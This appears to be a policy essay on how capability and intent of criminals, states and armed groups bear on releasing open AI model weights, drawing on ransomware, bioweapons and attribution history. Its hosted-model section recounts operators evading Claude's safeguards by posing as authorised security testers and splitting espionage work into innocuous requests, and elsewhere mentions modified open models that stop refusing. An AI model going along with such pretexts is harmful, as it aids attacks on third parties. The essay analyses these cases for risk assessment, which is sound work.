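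The attack hurt DarkSide's business. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, but American investigators recovered most of the coins. Within days of the attack, DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. This gave other gangs a good reason to avoid causing fuel shortages.

The statement is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because DarkSide made it after the damage was done. The FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers behind another ransomware group, BlackCat, to DarkSide. In December 2023, after the FBI disrupted BlackCat's operations, the group told affiliates that they could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants. It kept only its ban on attacking Russia and some of Russia's neighbours, presumably because police there could reach its members.

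Two months later a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Pharmacies and hospitals struggled for weeks to process claims, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom. Police pressure seems to have made BlackCat more reckless, although it had helped end DarkSide.

Other gangs have behaved inconsistently towards hospitals. In 2020, attackers who apparently meant to extort a German university hit Düsseldorf's university hospital instead, and handed over the decryption key when police told them of the mistake. In 2021, the Conti gang gave Ireland's health service a key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data, and recovery took months. In 2024, the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test result during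 the attack had contributed to a patient's death.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that from 2016 to 2021, ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The total would be higher if it included other patients. The gangs didn't need anyone to die, but many were willing to risk causing deaths.

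### Accidental catastrophe

Profit gives criminals a reason not to plan mass killing, but much less reason to avoid causing mass deaths by accident. A gang that locks a supplier's computers may not know which hospitals or water companies depend on that supplier. The gang suffers only a small part of the harm from a mistake, and it may not expect the police to find its members.

More attacks also make an accident more likely. Suppose each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally shutting down something that thousands of people need to stay alive. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 6% with 600 independent attacks and about 45% with 6,000, even though no criminal has become more hostile or more skilled.

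Automation could also make accidents more likely, because a gang that attacks thousands of companies would find it harder to check each target, as DarkSide's promise required. So far, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). A gang could also use a model to identify hospitals and avoid them, though whether it would do so depends on the consequences it expects from a mistake.

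It can also be hard to tell how far an attack spread. In the original version of its ARTEX alert, the FBI said that attackers who compromised a backup service had gained a route into the systems of more than 2,250 customers. The copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins. If investigators are unsure weeks afterwards how far the attack spread, the attackers may not have known either.

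This kind of accident is much less of a worry in biology, because a ransom gang has no reason to handle a dangerous virus.

### When criminals sell capability

Criminals can contribute to a catastrophe without wanting one, by selling someone else the means. A far-right French arms dealer sold reactivated guns, some of which reached Amedy Coulibaly, a jihadist who killed four hostages at a kosher supermarket in Paris in January 2015. The dealer didn't need to share Coulibaly's aims or know that the guns would reach him.

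AI lets people with little skill become sellers too. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write working ransomware without the model. A buyer could use it without knowing anything about AI.

A seller may also have no criminal intent. ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorised security testing, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copied it, and a paid version was available. ThreatRoundup reported a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these, so the count doesn't measure how many attackers there are, but it does show that withdrawing a popular tool may do little once people have copies.

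The same trade can happen with models. An open model that someone modifies to write scam messages and then sells may also have stopped refusing questions about pathogens, depending on how it was modified. Fraudsters who buy it would then be funding a model that a would-be mass killer can download. The seller might refuse to sell to such a person, if only for fear of the police, but an anonymous buyer has no reason to explain what the model is for.

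### What a tier gets wrong about criminals

A developer that assumes the worst about everyone at RAND's third level, which includes both criminal gangs and terrorists, will greatly overestimate how many of them would try to cause a catastrophe. It may also overestimate what a criminal group would spend, because a gang with a million dollars has no reason to spend it all on one attack when easier victims are available.

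A tier also understates the harm that criminals can do with modest abilities. It describes what one operation could achieve, so it doesn't account for a fall in costs that lets criminals launch a thousand attacks instead of a hundred. It also rates attackers by their own skill, though they may be able to rent what they lack. The gang of five in Zhang's example builds its own software around AI models, but a gang that bought the software could do much the same with less skill.

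A developer assessing the risk from criminals should therefore measure the cost of each successful attack as well as the hardest attack a model can complete, and compare that cost with what criminals pay for existing tools. The popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models suggests that many criminals will accept a weaker model if it is cheap and rarely refuses. A small open model could be more useful to them than a much stronger one that costs ten times as much to run.

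## Why do states leave weapons unused, and could AI change that?

Criminals avoid mass killing mostly because there is no money in it. Governments don't need to profit from an attack, and the strongest have far worse weapons than any gang, yet they rarely use them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Several countries have been able to spread disease on a large scale, but none has been shown to have done so since the Second World War.

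These states are in the top capability tier, so a developer that considered only capability would worry about them most. That could be a mistake if they are likely to stay restrained, but publishing a model might also weaken their restraint.

### Programmes that governments deny

The U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which violate the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans such weapons. It was less certain about China and Iran.

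| Country | American finding | The country's own declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | "Nothing new to declare" |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national programme | One filing, in 1990, with nothing to report |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s; too little information to say whether it was eliminated | Files every year, but has never disclosed an offensive programme |
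| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research such weapons | Some defensive studies only |

These findings depend on judgements about intent. The department defines a programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to produce or keep agents "for use or potential use as a weapon". Iran could use its legitimate laboratories to make such agents, but the department doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

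Russia rejects the accusations. Its foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition of the report for its "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Outsiders have few ways to settle the dispute because the biological treaty has no inspectors. By contrast, inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty had carried out more than 500 inspections in China by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

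The American findings have also changed. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2005 the State Department named six countries, including Cuba and Syria, as having or seeking biological weapons. Neither Cuba nor Syria has an entry in the biological section of the department's 2025 report. The 2018 report profiled only Russia in that section, and the 2019 report added other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). These differences may reflect changes in the programmes, the evidence or the department's willingness to make accusations.

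Outsiders underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then expanded its weapons work, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected a violation, but Western governments did not realise that the programme employed tens of thousands of people until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The State Department believes Russia took over the programme and never dismantled it.

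### What holds states back

The best-known restraint is fear of retaliation. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, killing thousands. By January 1991 it also had bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents, but it used neither chemical nor biological weapons against the American-led coalition. Iraq was at least as capable as before, but its new enemies had nuclear weapons, and President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein of a severe response. The warning may not have been the only reason for Iraq's restraint, since the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) still credits the American nuclear deterrent, along with two wide oceans, with making some threats to the country less acute.

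A contagious disease could also spread back to the country that released it. Japan's use of biological weapons in eastern China in 1942 reportedly infected thousands of its own soldiers. This risk restrains a country much less if the weapon is anthrax, which rarely passes between people, or if the country can vaccinate its population.

Many officers also doubt that these weapons are worth having. Diseases act slowly, wind can carry a chemical the wrong way, and trained troops have masks. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, describes a general view that chemical weapons have little military utility, but adds that they have killed thousands of people since 1993. They may be of little use against well-equipped soldiers but still useful against civilians, whom Syria's government attacked repeatedly with chlorine and sarin.

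Norms are harder to separate from self-interest. By the end of 2024, 186 states had joined the biological weapons treaty, and even those accused of breaking it deny doing so. Most nuclear powers, by contrast, advertise their weapons. A country can't openly threaten its enemies with a weapon it claims not to have, so the denials suggest that governments expect real consequences for admitting to one.

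The last restraint is fear of being identified. Retaliation and disgrace depend on someone identifying the attacker, but an epidemic can spread back to the attacker's country even if no one does. AI could therefore weaken some restraints by making attackers harder to identify, and others by making weapons easier to control.

### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence works less well against small attacks. In March 2018 Russian agents used the nerve agent novichok against a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but the nerve agent later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats in response. Two years later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from novichok too.

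Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom*, 2026). Russia called the claims "absurd insinuations" and argued that the chemical weapons treaty does not cover epibatidine (Kyiv Post, *Absurd Insinuations*). The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wanted the treaty's members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refused an investigation. That penalty would be much lighter than the sanctions Russia has already accepted over Ukraine.

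Better attribution does little to deter an attacker who can tolerate the likely punishment, and identifying the attacker was not the main problem in these cases. Britain accused Russia within days of the Salisbury attack, but this did not prevent the next poisoning.

North Korea is hard to deter from hacking for a similar reason, since it has been under heavy sanctions for years. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, a theft no ordinary government would risk for money. In May 2017, its WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

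A month after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware. The attackers spread it through Ukrainian accounting software, but it soon reached multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. American officials estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. It also spread back to Russia and infected the state oil company Rosneft, as a disease used as a weapon might. Russia may not have wanted the damage outside Ukraine, but it accepted a serious risk of causing it.

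Other governments gain access to a target and don't use it. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group's targets made little sense for ordinary spying and that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

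Volt Typhoon is difficult to place on a capability–intent matrix because its intent to cause damage might be low in peacetime and very high during a war over Taiwan. An analyst who gave it a single intent score would have to choose between the two or average them. Recording the condition under which China might act would be more useful.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators have to trace an attack to particular people, and then to whoever gave the order. In hacking cases they usually start with technical traces, such as reused code, rented servers and the hours when the attackers were active. Attackers can fake some of these traces. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software containing false clues that pointed to North Korea, but researchers noticed that part of the evidence was forged.

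Governments can also spy on the attackers. Dutch newspapers reported that the country's intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. Such evidence can be very convincing to the government that has it, but publishing it may reveal the source.

| Incident | Government accused | Time until Western governments accused it | Some of the evidence |
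|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, March 2018 | Russia | Eight days | The nerve agent; later, camera footage and travel records |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | Seven months | Code shared with earlier attacks; email accounts |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Under eight months | Mostly secret at first; a later indictment named six officers |
| Navalny's death, February 2024 | Russia | Two years | Samples; his imprisonment |

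The laboratory evidence in the Navalny case depended on people smuggling samples out of Russia, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). The laboratories could identify the toxin but not who administered it. To identify who was responsible, the five governments argued that Russia had "the means, motive and opportunity" because Navalny was in its custody. They used capability and intent to help identify a culprit after an attack, much as police do.

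Scientific evidence has limits in biological cases too. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI used genetic analysis to trace the spores to a flask at an American army laboratory. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. The FBI's case also relied on laboratory records, emails and the suspect's behaviour.

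### What a company can see on its own servers

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the company that runs it may have a record of the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

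Anthropic could see more than a victim would. The operators had told the model they worked for a security company and were running authorised tests, and had broken the job into small requests that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic saw which targets they chose and where the model failed, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning the victims.

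Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state was responsible, but it published little evidence that outsiders could check, and several security researchers complained about this. A company's records show what an account did, but connecting the account to a government usually takes other evidence, especially if the attacker used a false name or a stolen account.

With open weights, the attackers could have run the model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can't trace misuse to a source in that case. The victims would still have their own records, but no company could have compared all thirty attacks or warned organisations that hadn't noticed anything wrong. Losing that early warning may matter more than losing evidence about who was responsible.

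### Does private use weaken deterrence?

Western governments identified those behind WannaCry, NotPetya and the Salisbury attack without any records from an AI company. They relied on code, travel records, intelligence sources and the attackers' mistakes. Most of this evidence would still be available if the attackers had used a private model, which is a good reason to doubt that open weights will make states' attacks anonymous.

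But AI could weaken the other evidence. A model can write new code for every attack, leaving investigators fewer habits to recognise, and it can imitate another group's language or style. It can also replace some of the staff who might otherwise defect, boast or forget to hide their location. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

A less obvious problem is that the list of suspects may grow, which would weaken the case against any one of them even if the evidence stayed the same. Suppose investigators find a trace that is five times as likely if country A carried out an attack as if any other country did. If only one other country could have done it, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is guilty is 5 in 6, or 83%. If nine other countries could have done it, and all ten were equally likely beforehand, the chance is 5 in 14, or 36%.

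Evidence of motive can make up for this. If the victim was an exile whom A had been threatening for years, A might be ten times as likely to be responsible as any of the other nine countries, even before investigators consider the trace. With the same trace, the chance of A's guilt would then be about 85%. So as capability spreads, investigators may have to rely more on judging intent, which analysts often find difficult with governments they know little about.

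A large fall in the chance of being caught may not matter if the punishment is severe enough. In another invented example, a government would gain $1 billion from an attack, and retaliation would cost it $100 billion. The attack would lose money on average if the chance of retaliation was above 1%, so a fall from 90% to 40% should not tempt the government. But if the only punishment was sanctions costing $1.5 billion, the attack would pay on average whenever the chance of punishment was below 67%, so the same fall would make it worthwhile.

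This suggests that weaker attribution would mostly encourage theft, spying and sabotage, which states already carry out. But that conclusion depends on victims retaliating in proportion to how sure they are who attacked, and real governments might not. A president might order a military strike when 90% sure but do nothing when 40% sure, and then even a catastrophic attack could go unpunished. A developer shouldn't dismiss this possibility, because doubling the small chance that states attempt such an attack could outweigh every other effect of a release.

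AI can help investigators too. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Models can also compare large amounts of code and translate intercepted messages far faster than people can. In biology, Alley and colleagues reported in 2020 that, about 70% of the time, a model could tell which of more than 1,300 laboratories had engineered a piece of DNA. The method learns from designs that laboratories have shared, so it would probably be much worse at identifying a secret weapons laboratory that has shared none.

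### Which states would gain from a model?

A state with a mature weapons programme probably has little need for a public chatbot. The State Department judges that Russia can already produce and deploy biological agents, and reports that it is renovating a former Soviet virus weapons centre. Such a programme has specialists and decades of secret test records that a public model can't have learned from. The most capable states can also train their own models or steal someone else's.

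Weaker programmes might gain more from AI, though not in every area. The State Department says that China, which has some of the world's best AI developers, can probably use public AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, but probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. A downloaded model could similarly give a country under sanctions expertise, but the equipment would still be hard to get.

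Tse and colleagues observe that the size of the largest open models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Even a poor government could afford the computing power much more easily than a lone attacker could. With open weights, that government could also use a model without depending on an American company that might refuse its business or monitor its use.

In February 2026 Anthropic published its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added that this was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of the relevant actors. Zhang reports that Anthropic was unable to confidently rule out such help, but omits its judgement that the model could not provide it.

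The assessment relied mainly on experts working on the problem with the model's help. In one trial, 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to plan new biological work. Those using a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

In a second trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. An average below 1.8 would have counted as a serious warning. Anthropic had previously set this threshold at 4.5 and lowered it after consulting experts, so a model now has to perform better to trigger the warning. The Opus 4.6 result would not have triggered it at either threshold.

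These results are only modest evidence about states. A weapons programme has years to work and its own laboratories, so it can test a plan, find out what went wrong and try again. But with those advantages, it may also need less help than someone working alone for three days.

Anthropic later stopped defining the threshold in terms of states. Under version 3.3 of its safety policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, reports that for Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.1, the company tested whether a "well-resourced team" could do without such specialists. The newer wording is easier to test, but it no longer distinguishes a government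 that fears retaliation from a private group that doesn't.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 are both closed models. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. Developers of open models will therefore soon face the same questions about states, but they won't be able to withdraw a model if they get the answer wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists and would deny both powerful AI instead of relying on deterrence. This makes sense as a precaution, since such states may have less to lose from further sanctions. But their leaders still want to survive and stay in power. North Korea steals money constantly and has avoided a full-scale war for more than seventy years, so it seems quite sensitive to how severely others would respond.

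### Insiders, proxies and leaks

A government that holds back from using its weapons may still employ someone who would use them. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks was a vaccine researcher for the American army. If AI helped a state programme expand, more people would have access to dangerous materials. If AI instead let the programme run with fewer staff, fewer people could steal from it, but fewer could also expose it, as Pasechnik exposed the Soviet one.

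North Korea also places its own people inside foreign companies. Its IT workers get remote jobs under false identities, and Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some had used Claude to pass interviews and do the work. An insider at an AI company could try to copy its unpublished models. A government doesn't need an insider to get a model with published weights, because it can download them.

States use proxies partly to avoid blame. In February 2017, two women wiped the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought it was a television prank. Neither had the skill to make VX and, if they were telling the truth, neither meant to hurt anyone. The people who had hired them had the capability and the intent, so an analyst who rated the women individually would have scored them near zero on each.

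Armed groups that work with a state can keep the skills they learn. Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars spread practical knowledge that open models can't supply, such as how to use a weapon while someone is trying to stop it. They note that wars have so far spread human skill this way, not knowledge of AI. They also worry that autonomous weapons and faster decisions could leave governments less time to restrain the groups they support. Cold War proxy conflicts never led to a direct war between the great powers, but leaders usually had hours to decide what to do.

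A state's capability can also reach others who don't share its restraint. The US National Security Agency developed a hacking tool called EternalBlue and used it secretly for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack in May, and Russia in the NotPetya attack in June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

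## What happens when intent changes after weights are released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including people who don't intend harm now but may later. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep them indefinitely, while an intent rating describes an actor only at the time of the assessment. The assessment could therefore be right about everyone on the day of release and still fail to identify someone who later misuses the model.

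Governments have had similar trouble with weapons. By 1979 the United States had delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran, then an ally. A revolution that year left the aircraft with a hostile government, but the planes needed American spare parts, which Washington stopped supplying. In the 1980s an American supplier shipped anthrax cultures to Iraq with the US government's approval. Iraq could grow more of the bacteria itself, and it had anthrax weapons by the time it fought the United States in 1991. Published weights are more like the anthrax cultures, because anyone can copy them and they need no spare parts, though they need a computer to run on.

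### How intent changes

An individual can become radicalised. Mohammad Sidique Khan, who led the 2005 London bombers, had been a popular learning mentor at a primary school in Leeds.

A leader can redirect a whole group. Cragin and Daly describe how Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which had spent years fighting Egypt's government, turned against the United States. Its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, signed Osama bin Laden's call to attack Americans in February 1998, and members helped bomb two US embassies that August. An analyst's intent score from January would have been badly out of date by then. Many members objected to the change and voted al-Zawahiri out in 1999, but the group struggled without him, asked him back in 2000, and merged with al-Qaeda in 2001.

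A peace process can split an armed group. When leaders of the Provisional IRA negotiated with the British government, some fighters rejected the talks and founded the Real IRA, taking several skilled bomb-makers with them. Most of the original group became less dangerous, but the people who still wanted to fight kept some of its most useful skills. A breakaway faction could take a downloaded model just as easily.

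War can change intent within months. Many Shia Muslims in southern Lebanon at first welcomed Israel's 1982 invasion because they were tired of the Palestinian fighters based there. As the occupation continued, local militias began to resist, and that November the movement that became Hizballah attacked the Israeli military headquarters in Tyre. A coup or revolution can change a state's intent just as fast, as the revolution in Iran did.

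New enemies have usually needed time to become capable. Cragin and Daly estimate that the Peruvian guerrilla group Shining Path took about ten years to progress from simple attacks to attacks on guarded targets. Hizballah became a serious threat in two or three years because Iran sent more than 1,500 Revolutionary Guards, who trained its members in reconnaissance and bombing. A model can't replace all of that practical instruction, but if it replaced even part, governments would have less time between a group becoming hostile and becoming dangerous.

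### The 22 groups since 2002

Cragin and Daly did most of their research in 2002, and many of the groups they scored have since changed a great deal.

| Group | Later history | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| FARC | Made peace with Colombia's government in 2016, though some fighters refused | Intent |
| AUC, Colombian paramilitaries | Disbanded by 2006, though some members formed criminal gangs | Intent, in part |
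| Nepal's Maoists | Made peace in 2006 and led the government in 2008 | Intent |
| Moro Islamic Liberation Front, Philippines | Made peace in 2014 and went on to lead a regional government | Intent |
| ETA | Ended its campaign in 2011 and disbanded in 2018 | Intent, after police had weakened it |
| GSPC | Joined al-Qaeda in 2006 and bombed UN offices in Algiers in 2007 | Intent |
| Tamil Tigers | Sri Lanka's army destroyed the group in 2009 | Capability |
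| November 17, Greece | Police broke up the group from 2002 | Capability |
| Abu Sayyaf | Bombed a ferry in 2004, killing 116 people, but later lost most of its strength | Capability, up and then down |
| Lashkar-e-Toiba | Killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008 | Capability, at least as analysts saw it |

The Tamil Tigers lost their capability when they were defeated, but an American analyst would have rated them zero overall both before and after, because they had shown so little hostility to the United States. FARC's peace agreement mainly changed what its members wanted. Some returned to war three years later, in 2019, under Iván Márquez, who had been the group's chief negotiator, so even a signed agreement did not reliably predict what particular people would do.

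Lashkar-e-Toiba is the most worrying case. Cragin and Daly gave it 2 out of 5 for capability. Six years later, after long reconnaissance, ten of its gunmen attacked hotels, a railway station, a café and a Jewish centre in Mumbai. Such a coordinated operation would earn a 5 on the same scale and raise the group's product of intent and capability from 8 to 20, second only to al-Qaeda's 25.

Some of that apparent change was probably an error in the original score. Lashkar-e-Toiba was given a 2 for capability, but in December 2000 it had attacked an army garrison inside Delhi's Red Fort, which seems to meet the definition of a strike on a guarded target and so scores a 4. Hamas, which was also given a 2, carried out the attack of October 7, 2023.

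Most changes in intent in the table were towards peace, but they don't cancel out the danger from groups that became more hostile. A developer can publish a closed model's weights after a feared group makes peace, but can't withdraw published weights after a peaceful group turns hostile.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The usual illustration, as in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, is a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth. It can still clear the forest later if it waits, but clearing it now ends the choice.

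Here is a version for model weights, with invented numbers. Publishing now is worth 100 to society, and publishing in a year is worth 90. There is a 5% chance that a hostile actor appears who would use the weights to cause a loss of 1,000. Suppose for now that waiting a year would certainly reveal this actor, and that the developer would then keep the model closed, which is worth zero.

| Choice | 5% chance of a hostile actor | 0.5% chance |
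|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 100 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 95 |
| Wait, then release if no hostile actor appears | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 | 0.995 × 90 = 89.55 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

At 5% the developer should wait, and at 0.5% it should release now. The two choices are equal at about 1.1%.

An analyst who compared only releasing now with never releasing would approve the release at 5%, since 50 is better than zero. They would miss the extra 35.5 from waiting, which the OECD calls the quasi-option value. Waiting has the higher average payoff here, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

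### When waiting reveals little

Fisher also stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If the developer learned nothing and published in a year anyway, waiting would be worth 90 − 50 = 40, less than releasing now.

As an intermediate case, suppose that if there is a hostile actor, waiting a year has a 50% chance of revealing it. Waiting is then worth 62.75 in the 5% case, still more than the 50 from releasing now. Releasing now is better only if the chance of discovery is below about 22%. But even with a 50% chance of discovery, waiting would lose its advantage if false alarms led the developer to keep the model closed in 15% of the harmless cases.

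The example assumes that the hostile actor appears within the year, but intent can change at any time. Suppose the 5% chance is spread evenly over ten years, and the weights stay equally useful throughout. By waiting a year, the developer then learns about only a tenth of the danger, and the value of waiting is 44.55, less than releasing now. Waiting a second year, at a further cost of 10, lowers the value to 39.2. So waiting works well when the developer expects to learn something specific soon, such as the result of a safety test or whether a ceasefire holds, but it is a poor defence against the general possibility that someone will turn hostile.

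The evidence a developer gathers before releasing weights is often about capability. When Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, the partners could find out what the model could do, but not who would want to misuse it in 2028. Hosting the model first would give the developer some evidence about intent, though patient attackers might wait for the weights.

Hosting also means the developer gives up less by waiting. If a year of hosted access were worth 6 in the example and caused no harm, waiting would be worth 95.55 in the 0.5% case, slightly more than releasing now. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of his conclusions about this kind of option need changing when the choice isn't all or nothing, as is the case for a developer who can choose among several stages of access.

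*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening models only when there is credible evidence that developers and others can effectively mitigate the risks. This is a sensible default for the most dangerous models, but applied strictly, it would block the release in the 0.5% case, where publishing immediately does more good on average. The standard would also be hard to meet for changes in intent, since nobody can show today that a stranger will stay peaceful.

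### Arguments for releasing anyway

Delay also has drawbacks. In the OECD's example of climate change, waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but lets warming continue. Keeping a model closed can likewise leave a hospital without a tool that would have helped it find weaknesses in its network. In the 5% case with perfect information, the loss from delay would have to exceed 47 of the original 100 for releasing now to be better, but with weak information a much smaller loss would be enough.

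The size of the possible loss matters at least as much. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. If the loss in the example were 100 instead of 1,000, then even with a 5% chance of a hostile actor, releasing now would be worth 95, compared with 85.5 for waiting.

Old models also become less useful to attackers, and this may happen before the attackers' intent changes. Lashkar-e-Toiba attacked Mumbai six years after being scored, and FARC made peace fourteen years after being scored. Few attackers would now choose a model from 2020. If the weights in the ten-year example were useful for only the first three years, the chance of serious misuse would fall from 5% to 1.5%, and the value of releasing now would rise from 50 to 85.

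A released model can become less dangerous as it ages, so a release shouldn't be treated as equally dangerous forever. But correct instructions for making a poison stay correct, and people can improve old weights with further training and new tools. An old model becomes less dangerous partly because attackers can get a better one. If the better one is also open, the danger now comes from the newer release.

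Defences may also improve as companies fix software and governments prepare for epidemics. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient society is when the developer publishes it. Better defences reduce the long-term danger from weights that are already public, but the prospect of better defences also gives the developer another reason to wait until they are ready before publishing.

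Events in June 2026 illustrated the argument that rivals will release similar models anyway. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The next day Z.AI published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

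The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere, though the new safeguards may also explain it. Anthropic was able to withdraw its models and restore them, whereas Z.AI could do neither with GLM-5.2.

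Rivals have commercial reasons to keep releasing weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling products around them. But future releases aren't certain. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observed in August that Chinese releases had continued and that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with control.

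A rival's model would supply most of the benefits as well as most of the harm, which people who make this argument sometimes forget. Suppose it would supply 80% of both. In the 5% case, releasing now would add 10 and waiting would add 17.1, so the developer should still wait. The rival's plans change the answer only if they reduce the harm from a release by a larger percentage than they reduce its benefits.

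### What can still help after release

If a developer or government later decides that a published model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues say the response has to come from everyone else who handles it. Websites that host models can remove the original and its modified versions, or ask who is downloading them, but they can't delete copies on private computers. A developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch. Researchers are developing hidden markers that identify which model a modified copy came from. Attackers can defeat these markers with some effort, and the markers would mostly help investigators after harm has occurred.

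Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is one safeguard that stays with the weights whoever holds them. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences, because further training restores missing knowledge less easily than it removes refusals. However, the developer has to do this before release, and an attacker can still give the model the missing documents as input.

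Governments can watch for signs that intent has changed. Cragin and Daly's histories suggest reassessing a group when it gets a new leader, splits or allies with a more hostile organisation. They also list signs that a group is trying to become more capable, including recruiting technical specialists and looking for outside sources of weapons. They found that groups are especially vulnerable to counterterrorism during such transitions, so noticing a change early may help the authorities act on it.

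This is more difficult with hackers. Kolva, Ante and Folk (2023), in *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks*, point out that a terrorist's attack and a criminal's might differ by only a few keystrokes or none. They want analysts to develop warning signs specific to terrorists, but acknowledge that public information about terrorist hacking is extremely limited. Companies that host models could add some evidence by reporting what their users try to do, since people running open models may be trying similar things. Lopez Conte (November 2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warned that policy had not kept pace with the spread of open AI among malicious groups.

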